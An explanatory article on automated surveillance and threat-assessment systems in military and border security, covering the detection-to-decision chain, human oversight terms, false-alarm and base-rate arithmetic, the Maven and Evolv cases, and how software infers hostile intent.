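# Automated surveillance and threat assessment in military and security use: errors and human oversight

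## What automated surveillance and threat-assessment systems do

Automated surveillance and threat-assessment systems help armed forces, border agencies and other security services watch an area and identify possible threats. Sensors produce far more data than people can look at. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of imagery from the company's satellites, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Software therefore reviews the data first, finding, labeling and following objects. Some systems also estimate whether an object is hostile or suggest a response. A person then reviews the output, and armed forces rely on that person to catch the software's mistakes.

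Armed forces have used computerised aids for decades, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) recount in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. The older tools contain no machine learning and follow rules that a programmer wrote. For example, a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer for the same figures. Newer tools extract statistical patterns from large collections of examples. Nobody writes down the rule such a model uses to tell a lorry from a tank, so its errors are harder to explain.

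### From sensor to decision

In an invented example, sensors at a fenced military base record 10,000 tracks a day, where a track is one object followed over time. One of these tracks is a person walking towards the fence after dark.

The first step is detection. The system takes raw sensor data (radar returns, video frames, heat images) and marks that something is present at a certain place and time. At this stage, the object could be a person walking, a deer or a loose tarpaulin.

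Classification assigns a type, such as person, vehicle or aircraft, to the detected patch of image or signal, usually with a score for how well the object fits the type. The people who set up the system choose a threshold, the score above which it raises an alert.

Tracking joins detections from successive moments, and sometimes from several sensors, into a single path. It outputs a position, speed, heading and history. If a person passes behind a shed and reappears, the software may mistakenly open a second track or attach that person's history to someone else. Many systems run tracking and classification at the same time, since a few seconds of movement often help to tell a person from an animal.

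The next step is identification, which means determining whether the object is friendly, enemy or civilian. A camera can seldom determine this alone, so the software or the operator has to combine the track with outside information, such as a coded radio reply from a friendly aircraft, a list of the patrols out that night, or intercepted communications. Quite often, the evidence supports only the answer "unknown". The walker in plain clothes, for example, might be an off-duty guard, a farmer or a scout.

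Intent assessment is the step at which software estimates whether a detected person, vehicle or aircraft means to do harm. The software uses the track's history and setting, such as the route, pauses, time of day, what the person carries and how earlier attackers behaved. It then produces a score or a label such as "suspicious" or "hostile". Intent is one part of threat assessment, the wider judgement of how dangerous something is, which also covers capability and opportunity. For example, a lost hunter with a rifle thirty metres from the fence has the capability and the opportunity to do harm, because of the weapon and the short distance, but does not intend to.

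Some systems also recommend actions. They take the assessed tracks and the forces available and return options, often ranked, such as continuing to watch, sending a patrol or firing. In the last step, a person sees whatever the screen shows of the earlier steps and decides whether to approve, refuse or ask for more information. Before a strike is approved, military procedure adds target vetting, which checks that the intelligence behind a target is accurate and current. Nadibaidze and colleagues list the stages of targeting as designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving.

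Errors in one step carry over into later steps. If a tracker swaps two people's identities, the step that assesses intent receives the wrong history, and the reviewer at the end sees a single alert with no sign of the swap.

The most important division in the chain comes just before intent assessment. A surveillance-only system detects, labels and tracks objects, and leaves judgements of intent to people. One rough test of which side an output falls on is whether someone with a clear view of the object could check it on the spot. An observer could check "person with a rifle" but not "person about to attack", which concerns a state of mind and an event that has not happened. Identification is close to the division and can be hard to place. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that some machine-learning systems predict a person's links with a terrorist organisation, or rank within it, from the person's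 contacts. Such a prediction is formally about who someone is, but no camera could confirm it, and a commander may well treat it as a prediction of what the person will do.

A decision-support system is software that gives a commander information, rankings or recommendations without itself using force. The term covers both surveillance and threat assessment, since a map of labelled vehicles can support a decision without any estimate of intent. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that the word "support" can mislead, because in some uses the software appears to reduce the human role it is meant to assist.

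### Border towers, air defence and Maven

The US border towers are a fairly clear example of software that only does surveillance. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that runs them, made its autonomous towers a permanent programme in 2020. Each tower scans for movement with radar, photographs whatever moved, and checks the images for people or vehicles, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP designates autonomous surveillance towers along southern border a "program of record"*. The towers then alert agents when someone is approaching, according to FedScoop. The agents have to find out who the person is and why they have come. The United States has 830 surveillance towers along its borders and plans to have 2,300 by 2034, according to government audit figures publicised by EFF, a digital-rights group.

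CBP's formal requirements for the towers don't mention intent. The three key ones, set in 2021, are detection, availability and data transmission, according to the *DHS Annual Assessment* by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. But in its strategy for 2024 to 2028, quoted in The Intercept (2025), the Border Patrol expects autonomous technology to help it "detect, identify, and classify potential threats". An executive at the contractor GDIT told Defense One (2026) that a supplier had trained models on border terrain to recognise a cow, a person, a person with a long rifle, and a person with a backpack "full of potential contraband". The first three labels describe what a camera can see. The fourth adds a guess about what is in the backpack, which shows that the wording of a label can be enough to turn a description into a suspicion.

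Air-defence systems track faster objects and leave operators less time to respond. The Aegis Combat System, which the US Navy carries on cruisers and destroyers, uses radar to detect and follow aircraft and missiles around a ship. Speed, height and course help to distinguish an airliner from a fighter or an incoming missile, and friendly aircraft can answer a radio query with a code. An aircraft that doesn't answer is not necessarily an enemy, since its equipment may be broken or switched off. Aegis was aboard the USS Vincennes in 1988 when the cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the case as an example of a crew rejecting a machine's correct output. Air-defence software can also make a simple guess about intent without any machine learning, for example when a fixed rule ranks an aircraft as more dangerous because it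 is descending towards the ship.

Data-fusion platforms reach furthest along the chain, and the Maven Smart System is the leading American one. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to apply AI to drone footage. By December of that year, the US military had introduced the project's computer-vision models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it and built the platform. "Maven" alone still refers to the whole programme, including the object-recognition models, while the Maven Smart System is the software in which people view and use the results. The Marine Corps describes the system as government-owned and contractor-operated (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

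The platform combines on one map satellite and drone imagery, radar signals, intercepted communications, troop records and supply data, which used to be in eight or nine separate systems. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, used 179 data sources with it in 2024, and CSIS reports the number has risen significantly since. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box, and analysts remain responsible for checking the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user works in a single program to select a detection, compare the aircraft or weapons that could strike it by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike, and watch the result.

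Maven also uses language models, which let users question the data in ordinary words. It used Anthropic's Claude until 2026, when the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude after Anthropic refused to drop limits on its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the US agency for satellite and map intelligence, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. CSIS repeats his remark without an example from operations, so the remark is evidence that the capability exists but little evidence of how much commanders rely on it.

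Use of the Maven Smart System spread quickly in 2026. By March, all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region, had it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A Pentagon official said at a conference that about 50,000 people used it in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In October, the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level of its listed commands. NATO was also introducing the system, according to Rozouvan's *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System* (2026). The US Coast Guard included it in its plans in November, according to Harper's *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (2026).

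The war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, accounts for much of that growth. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credits Maven with helping US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order. CSIS writes that the platform can speed up targeting with no loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence concerns speed and staffing, not how often Maven's labels are right. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Fast processing also does not help if the underlying records are out of date, as they were for the school in Minab that a US missile hit on the first day of the war.

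### In the loop, on the loop

A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each action before it happens, and a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If the person is inattentive and does nothing, the first kind of system stops because no approval arrives, while the second keeps running.

The closest official American terms come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that binds the US armed forces. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further input, but its operators can stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. Supervised systems are easier to get approved when they defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons that are too fast or too numerous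 for a person to clear each shot. For that reason, systems with a human on the loop are usually found in air defence.

Under the directive, a weapon system can count as semi-autonomous even if its software finds, tracks and identifies potential targets, alerts the operator to them, prioritizes the selected ones and times the shot, provided the operator decides which targets to select. A human in the loop may therefore make one decision at the end of a long automated sequence. The directive covers only weapon systems, so it does not apply to camera towers or, on a plain reading, to software that merely recommends targets to people.

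Some specialists would drop the loop language. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy outlet, argues that it falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, and would instead emphasise the human judgement that authorises force before a weapon is deployed. This objection is fair for a missile already in flight but applies less to the review of alerts, where a person does approve or reject individual items. The official terms also cause confusion. In July 2026, with an update of the directive pending, the law and policy journal Just Security observed that people routinely conflate "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised".

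"The human" in these phrases is also usually more than one person. The operator reviews the system's alerts, and the commander authorises force. (The Department of Defense uses "operator" more broadly, for anyone who operates a platform or weapon system.) On the US–Canadian border, the operators are specialists who watch video from camera towers, and CBP has had trouble filling those posts, according to GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026). In a Maven targeting cell, they are the analysts who confirm or correct the labels. A commander who receives a target from such a cell may never look at the original video, and then depends on both the software and the operator's check. If the operator accepted the label without checking it, the commander's approval adds no further scrutiny.

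All of these arrangements depend on somebody noticing when the software is wrong. Why does that supervision fail even when the screen shows evidence of an error? If a label is easier to check than an estimate of intent, how much of the judgement should armed forces automate? And how should they design screens, procedures and lines of authority so that a reviewer has a real chance of stopping a mistake?

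## Why detectors raise false alarms and miss real threats

Reviewers of a surveillance system's output mostly see alerts. Some alerts are false, and some hostile tracks never trigger one. Poor software explains part of this, but where the alert threshold is set and how rare real threats are explain at least as much, and they cause problems even for a very good detector.

### How an image or a radar return becomes an alert

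A digital image is a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. Most current image detectors are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions that turn this grid into boxes, each with a label and a score, usually between 0 and 1. Engineers train a detector on images in which people have marked the objects. An algorithm adjusts the multipliers in small steps until marked objects get high scores and everything else gets low ones. A single Maven model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the project.

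Radar detectors work with simpler data. The radar sends out a pulse and measures how much energy comes back from each distance and direction. Rain, waves and vegetation all reflect some energy, and the receiver's own electronics add noise, so the reading is never zero, even where there is no target. A common method scores each reading by dividing it by the average of its neighbours. A lorry in an empty field gets a high score, but a person crossing wet, windblown grass may score barely higher than the grass.

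The threshold then turns the score into a yes or a no. If the threshold is 0.70, an object that scores 0.71 raises an alert and one that scores 0.69 does not, although the two may look nearly identical. Early versions of Maven had a related fault, which Manson described to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The software assessed each still frame of a drone video separately and detected an object in some frames but not in others, so the markings flickered on and off. Engineers can reduce flicker by requiring a detection in several successive frames before raising an alert. This delays alerts, and a person who is visible for only a moment may never trigger one.

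### Moving the threshold

Four terms describe how well a detector works. The hit rate is the share of hostile tracks that raise an alert, and the miss rate is the share that don't. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless tracks that raise an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. Vendors and journalists sometimes use "false-alarm rate" to mean the share of alerts that are wrong, which can be a very different number. In the example below, 1% of harmless tracks raise an alert, but about 95% of alerts are wrong.

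The hypothetical perimeter has 10,000 tracks a day, of which 5 are hostile. Suppose its detector flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 1% of the harmless ones. Calculating how these rates change with the threshold requires an assumption about how the detector's scores are distributed. A standard choice is two bell curves of equal width, with the harmless tracks centred on a lower score than the hostile ones. The 95% and 1% figures then place the centres about four standard deviations apart, which is enough to calculate both rates at any other threshold.

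| Harmless tracks flagged | Hostile tracks flagged | False alerts in a day | Hostile tracks missed in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 500 | 5 |
| 1% | 95% | 100 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 10 | 95 |
| 0.01% | 60% | 1 | 200 |

All four rows describe the same invented detector. Each lower threshold catches more intruders, but with a growing number of false alerts for each additional one. Going from the strictest setting to the next adds about 9 false alerts for each additional hostile track caught, the next step adds about 130, and the last adds 2,000. The software cannot determine whether catching one more intruder is worth 2,000 wasted checks. That depends on what an intruder could do and how many guards are available. Reducing both errors at once requires a detector that separates the two curves better, for example through a sharper sensor or more suitable training images.

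### The Evolv scanners

Evolv Express, a commercial walk-through weapons scanner, has the same trade-off. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects under clothing or in bags. Evolv advertised that people could walk through without emptying their pockets. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, said Express scanners were in more than 800 schools when it brought a complaint against the company in November 2024.

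In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife through one of the scanners and later stabbed another student with it. Circuit Magazine, a security trade publication, identifies the school as Thomas R. Proctor High School in Utica, New York, whose district had spent $3.7 million on the system. After the stabbing, school officials raised the sensitivity, in effect lowering the alarm threshold. The false-alarm rate doubled to 50%, according to Gizmodo's account of the FTC's court filing, or roughly one false alarm for every two people scanned, according to Circuit Magazine. At that rate, a school with 1,000 pupils would have to check about 500 bags every morning.

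The FTC alleged that the problem went beyond one school. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the complaint as alleging that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that the higher settings that might have caught them produced false positive rates of up to 50%. In 2023 Evolv offered schools a more sensitive setting intended to find more knives. According to the FTC, the company acknowledged that the scanners would still miss some knives, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that pupils could send harmless items around the scanner, which brought back much of the labour the scanner was supposed to save.

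Buyers had little chance of learning this from the published testing. Evolv cited a report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as independent validation. The complaint alleges that Evolv helped design the experiment and worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report. According to the advertising watchdog Truth in Advertising, a private report by the center found that the scanner missed large knives 42% of the time and certain pistols 8% of the time.

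Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested the FTC's figures at trial. The company disputes the allegations and stresses that the FTC did not challenge the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology (SecurityInfoWatch, *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, 2024). But Evolv's advice to schools is good evidence of the trade-off between false alarms and missed threats, because the company had no commercial reason to exaggerate it.

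### Why most alerts can be false even when the detector is good

The perimeter detector catches 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. Even so, about 95% of its alerts are false, because harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones by almost 2,000 to 1.

The calculation needs the hit rate *h*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the base rate *b*, which is the share of all tracks that really are hostile. Out of *N* tracks, *bN* are hostile, and they produce *hbN* true alerts. The other (1 − *b*)*N* tracks are harmless, and they produce *f*(1 − *b*)*N* false alerts. Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and *N* cancels:

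precision = *hb* / [*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

This is Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability given new evidence, which here is the alert. In the invented example, the 5 hostile tracks produce 4.75 true alerts a day on average, and the 9,995 harmless ones produce about 100 false alerts. Precision is 4.75 divided by about 104.7, or roughly 4.5%.

Odds make the reason easier to see. Before any alert, the odds that a track is hostile are 1 to 1,999. A hostile track is 95 times as likely as a harmless one to raise an alert, so an alert multiplies the odds by 95. The result is 95 to 1,999, or about 1 to 21. The alert is strong evidence, but the starting odds were so long that even strong evidence leaves "harmless" as the likelier answer. Precision changes enormously with the base rate, while the detector stays exactly the same:

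| Hostile tracks among 10,000 (invented) | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 99.5 | 32% |
| 500 | 475 | 95 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |

The last row resembles a typical laboratory trial, in which engineers use equal numbers of hostile and harmless examples to save time. A vendor could truthfully report that 99% of alerts in such a trial were correct, yet only 4.5% would be correct at the buyer's fence. For half the alerts at this perimeter to be correct, about 1 track in 96 would have to be hostile, which is about twenty times the actual share. A stricter threshold also raises precision. The strictest setting in the earlier table reaches 75% precision, but it misses two of the five hostile tracks each day.

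EFF reports that a 2024 trial of Evolv scanners in the New York subway involved 2,749 scans, with 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns. About 4% of the people without a weapon set off an alarm, far below the rate at the Utica school. Only about 9% of the alarms led to a knife, assuming an alarm preceded each find, and none led to a gun. The hit rate is unknown because the figures do not show how many weapons passed through without an alarm.

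A detector with low precision can still be useful. At the invented perimeter, it reduces 10,000 tracks to about 105 and keeps nearly all the hostile ones among them. A reviewer who can check 105 tracks properly is much better off than one who faces 10,000, though frequent false alarms also affect how carefully people look. The absence of an alarm is informative too, since only about 1 unflagged track in 40,000 is hostile. But the detector still misses one hostile track in twenty, which at 5 hostile tracks a day makes about 90 misses a year.

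Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, hides most of this. The perimeter detector is 99% accurate. A broken detector that never raised an alert would be 99.95% accurate, because it would classify every harmless track correctly.

### Why test results do not hold in the field

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate, treated as fixed so far, have to be estimated from a test, and they change when the system is moved to another place.

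Estimates of a detector's hit rate are often unreliable. Real attackers are rare, so testers usually hire people to play them. If a detector catches 19 of 20 staged intruders, its measured hit rate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%. Staged intruders may also behave differently from real ones.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a false alarm. Sapundzhi (2026), in *Design and Simulation Evaluation of an Embedded Multi-Sensor ADAS Architecture*, ran a collision-warning prototype for cars on 2,844 video sequences and got a false-alarm rate of 76% to 83%. Sapundzhi calls the figure unreliable because most of the clips show near misses, and the benchmark counted correct warnings about them as errors. A separate review of 113 scenarios found five nuisance alerts. Neither result gives a rate per hour of driving. Testers of a perimeter system face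 the same difficulty when somebody approaches the fence at night, stops and turns back.

The larger problem is that a detector's training images come from particular places. A network can learn to depend on any pattern that separates the labelled objects from the rest, including the colour of the ground behind them. When the ground changes, the scores change too, and the old threshold no longer gives the error rates measured in testing.

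The US military has seen this repeatedly with Maven. Its early models labelled clouds as flying school buses during operations in Somalia in 2017. A year later in Afghanistan, they labelled trees as people and rocks as buildings. *Point, click, destroy* recounts that models that later reached a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the software struggled with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says the targeting cell gathered more satellite imagery and had companies retrain the models overnight, after which the models began to find the tanks heading for Kyiv. Retraining can repair this kind of failure, but only after someone notices it and collects images from the new place.

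The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are out of date because they predate at least two years of retraining, during which computer vision improved quickly. A single percentage also does not distinguish a missed tank from a rock labelled as a tank. Livingstone gives no figure for analysts in bad weather, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to the software.

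An average also hides the cases in which the software does better than people. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd walking into view. When the Maven team later ran the software on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second. Yet long after its introduction in Ukraine, Maven was still producing ten false detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, a search of 100 square kilometres would produce 1,000 false detections. If the area held ten real vehicles and the software found them all, about 1% of its detections would be correct.

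No newer official accuracy rate for Maven appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs the project's image models, has talked more about speed. Defense One (2025) reports that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection as a potential target had fallen by 80%, which the agency's director, Frank Whitworth, attributed partly to better models. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, the agency's head called processing speed the best measure of a year's progress. Speed matters against moving targets, but a faster detector with the same error rates produces the same mix of true and false alerts sooner.

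Bad conditions usually increase both errors. In the invented example, suppose fog lowers the scores of hostile tracks by one standard deviation and drifting shapes raise the scores of harmless tracks by the same amount. If the threshold stays the same, the hit rate falls from 95% to 74%, and the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to about 9%. The operator then gets more than 900 false alerts a day, and precision drops to 0.4%. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alerts but miss even more intruders. Small physical problems can also disrupt detection. Manson told Hendrix that ocean spray on the lens of a small drone boat could interrupt the software's tracking of a ship.

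### Deception and false confidence

Detectors also face opponents who look for their errors and deliberately try to cause them. Camouflage keeps a real target's score below the threshold, and decoys raise the score of something worthless. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because of camouflage. He considers it effective in large offensives, where forces do not hide. His estimate comes from experience rather than a published test, but he sells semi-autonomous drones and so has little reason to understate what they can do.

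Deception also makes the miss rate from a test a poor guide to the next attack, because the opponent chooses the conditions. An intruder who discovers which approach the detector misses can use it every time and tell others, so a detector with a 5% miss rate in testing may miss more than 1 in 20 real intruders.

The score a system displays may not warn a reviewer of such errors. Many systems show it as a confidence, such as "tank, 90%", but this is accurate only if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 labels shown with 90% confidence are correct. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Livingstone writes that Daniel Simpson, then a major general responsible for Air Force intelligence and surveillance, called it "confidently wrong" and attributed the errors to training on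 the wrong data.

Many classifiers can give high confidence to a wrong label because they divide a total of 100% among the labels they have. A model that has only "tank", "lorry" and "car" must divide the 100% among those three even when the camera points at a tractor, and "lorry" may well get 90%. That figure shows only how well "lorry" fits compared with the other two labels, not whether any of the three is correct.

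Careful calibration helps, but the resulting probabilities depend on the base rate in the calibration data. Suppose engineers calibrate the perimeter system on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks. In that data, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that a track is hostile. At the fence, the starting odds are 1 to 1,999, so the same score means odds of 9 to 1,999, or a probability of about 0.45%. The screen will still show 90% unless somebody corrects for the difference in base rates.

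## How software infers hostile intent, and where the inference fails

No sensor can measure intent, so software has to infer it from observable cues, such as an aircraft's rate of descent or a rifle in a man's hands. Developers base the link between cues and intent on written rules, tables of probabilities, the judgements of experienced people or records of past cases.

### Rules for scoring aircraft

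Aircraft are the simplest case because they offer few cues, most of which radar can measure. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) proposes a system with three levels of model running side by side. The lowest level only alerts the operator. It does so when an aircraft enters a prohibited zone, flies at a forbidden height or uses electronic countermeasures, or when its speed differs from its recent average by more than a set number of standard deviations.

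The next level gives each aircraft a number between 0 and 1 for each protected site. Suppose an aircraft is 20 km from a base, flying at 200 metres per second on a course 10 degrees off the direct line to it. Its heading score is the cosine of that angle, 0.98, and an aircraft flying away scores 0. The aircraft in the example could reach the base in about 100 seconds, and if it holds its course, it will pass 3.5 km from the base at its closest. The software converts this time and distance to the same 0-to-1 scale, giving higher scores to earlier arrivals and closer passes, and ranks the aircraft.

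Roux and van Vuuren describe heading and position as "capable of measuring intent", but an airliner descending towards a civilian runway just beyond the base could produce the same three figures. They also largely assume that the aircraft are hostile. Their design ranks enemy aircraft and excludes transport and reconnaissance aircraft because these pose no direct threat. If operators apply such a ranking to unidentified aircraft, it reflects opportunity more than intent, because the aircraft at the top is the one that could do harm soonest.

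Identification signals help, though not always. Roux and van Vuuren write that, in a conventional war, rules may class an aircraft as unknown or hostile if it responds incorrectly to an identification challenge, has no insignia or gives off smoke. A damaged airliner with a burning engine and failed electronics could meet two of those criteria.

*Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (2019) softens the cut-offs with fuzzy logic, so a speed can be, say, 60% "medium" and 40% "fast". One of its rules rates the threat as high when, among other conditions, an aircraft is close, fast and low, is of a very lethal type and appears to be on a strike mission. The software applies every rule that fits at least partly and combines the results. Users also enter a "conflict level", from 0 for peacetime to 1 for full-scale war, which changes the intent that the system assigns.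 It is reasonable to expect more attacks in wartime, but an operator who sees "strike" may not realise that the label partly reflects the conflict level a colleague entered.

### Models of expert judgement

Rule-based methods depend on expert opinion, as Taşdemir and Atan (2026) note in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*. The US Navy began to study expert opinion closely after the Vincennes case and after another ship, the USS Stark, failed to recognise a real threat.

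For *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher drew on studies of navy personnel with experience in Aegis control rooms. The personnel used up to 18 cues, six of which mattered most: the aircraft's origin, identification reply, altitude, distance from a commercial air route and radar emissions, and intelligence reports. They first guessed the type of aircraft, which set a baseline threat rating, and then adjusted the rating as data arrived. Liebhaber and Feher turned this process into an algorithm. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating, and 500 knots adds 1.8.

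The algorithm's ratings correlated at 0.708 with those of 17 experienced people, which accounts for about half of the variation. A correlation of that size would give the reported p-value of .022 with only about ten aircraft. More importantly, the comparison measured agreement with the crews, not whether the crews were right about what the pilots intended. The crews may sometimes have been wrong, because Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that participants abandoned their first guess about an aircraft when the data conflicted with it. In about 36% of the cases with unexpected data, participants offered an explanation that reconciled the data with their guess. The algorithm was designed to follow the same process.

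Policy capturing is a more statistical way to copy a judge. Researchers show a person many cases in which the cues vary, record the person's rating of each, and fit an equation to the results:

rating = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is the value of a cue and each *w* is the weight that best reproduces the ratings. The weights are the person's "policy", which he or she may be unable to describe. In *The Reliability of Threat Assessment Judgments*, Brigham fitted such policies for police and military professionals, human-resources staff and students. Brigham hypothesized, among other things, that the experts would rely more on race. If developers build a threat model from judges who rely more on race, the software will give race the same weight for everybody it scores, and this will count as a success when the software is tested for agreement with the judges.

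### Probability tables

A Bayesian network is a diagram of boxes and arrows with a table of probabilities for each box. One box might represent intent, with arrows to boxes for route and speed. Suppose 60% of hostile walkers avoid the road, compared with 5% of harmless ones. When the sensors detect a walker off the road, the software multiplies the odds of hostility by 60/5, or 12, then updates them again for the next cue. The diagram can also include innocent causes. If a flood has closed the road, an arrow from "flood" to "route" lets the software treat the detour as weaker evidence of hostility.

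The highest level of Roux and van Vuuren's system estimates the probability that an aircraft will attack and destroy a particular site. Someone must supply it with data on the enemy's weapons and tactics, but Roux and van Vuuren describe data on enemy manoeuvres and doctrine as "near impossible to obtain". They therefore suggest that the model typically run in the background and alert the operator only when one combination of aircraft, weapon and attack technique stands out clearly.

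Other methods allow for more uncertainty. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes software that combines several classifiers. When their results conflict, it can assign belief to a group such as "fighter or bomber" instead of choosing one. This is sensible, since a forced answer may be worse than "unknown". The software also starts over when new observations differ sharply from earlier ones, because a pilot's plans can change mid-flight.

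### Scoring people by routine and contacts

Software that assesses people often uses their habits and relationships as cues. A pattern-of-life system records where and when a person or vehicle normally moves, then scores either departures from that routine or its resemblance to the routines of known fighters. An association score rates someone by their links to others, such as calls to a suspect's number, shared group chats or visits to the same address. In a simple version, each link adds points according to how suspicious the other person is. The software repeats the calculation across the network, so suspicion spreads from a few known suspects to their contacts, and then to their contacts' contacts.

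Relatives, doctors and journalists can have many links to militants for innocent reasons. Slides from the US National Security Agency, which The Intercept published in 2015, described a program that searched Pakistani phone records for people who travelled and made calls in the way that al-Qaeda couriers did. One of its top results was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work included interviewing militants.

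### Three cues or one fact

All these methods combine cues, and a common mistake is to count the same evidence more than once. At the hypothetical perimeter, 5 of the 10,000 daily tracks are hostile, so the odds before any cue are 1 to 1,999. Suppose the software looks for three cues, each ten times as likely to appear in a hostile track as in a harmless one, and a walker's track shows all three. If the cues are independent, they multiply the odds by 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000. The odds become 1,000 to 1,999, a probability of about 33%.

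But suppose the three cues are that the walker came from a house on a watch list, that his phone is often at that house, and that an intelligence summary mentions a suspicious man who lives there. All three repeat the same fact, so the odds should rise only tenfold, to 10 to 1,999, which is a probability of about 0.5%. Software that multiplies all three factors will show 33%, almost 70 times the correct figure.

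Counting tracks makes the difference visible. The table assumes that each cue appears in 90% of hostile tracks and 9% of harmless ones.

| Invented perimeter, one day | Hostile tracks with all three cues | Harmless tracks with all three cues | Chance that such a track is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent cues | 3.6 | 7.3 | 33% |
| One fact stated three times | 4.5 | 900 | 0.5% |

Most real cues fall between these extremes. The correct calculation is

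final odds = starting odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

where *L*₁ is how much likelier the first cue is for a hostile track. *L*₂ is the same ratio for the second cue, but only among tracks that already show the first, and *L*₃ applies only among tracks that show both. If *L*₂ is 2 and *L*₃ is 1.5, the probability is about 1.5%.

Engineers can partly check whether the three cues are independent without data on confirmed attackers. Nearly all tracks are harmless, so they can count how many show all three cues each day. If the count is close to 900 instead of 7, the cues are not independent. A Bayesian network can then represent their shared source as a separate node, if the designer knows the cues share it.

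Repetition over time has the same effect. Under the standard rule for combining evidence in the family of methods that Bhutia and colleagues use, five readings that each give 60% belief to "hostile" and leave the rest undecided combine to give 99%. That is right for five independent sensors but too high for five consecutive stretches of one smooth flight, which contain much the same information. Filling in missing data, as Taşdemir and Atan's model does, carries a similar risk. If software guesses a missing identification reply from an aircraft's speed and course, the guess adds no new information.

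### Too few confirmed cases

Estimating how strongly a cue indicates hostility requires examples of hostile tracks, which are usually scarce. Suppose a base has confirmed ten attackers, and two of them showed a certain cue, compared with 2% of harmless people. Attackers appear ten times as likely to show the cue, but with only ten attackers, the 95% confidence interval for that factor runs from about 1.3, which would make the cue nearly worthless, to 28.

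Even confirming cases of hostile intent is hard, because confirmation requires an attack, a confession or a captured plan. If guards stop a man at the fence, nobody learns what he would have done next.

Researchers therefore rely heavily on simulation, where they specify the intent themselves and so know what it is. Bhutia and colleagues report 93% accuracy in classifying simulated aircraft as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. But they labelled the behaviour using predefined rules, so the figure mostly reflects how well the software recovers those rules. They also note that studies of military intent recognition share no public benchmark and each define intent in their own way.

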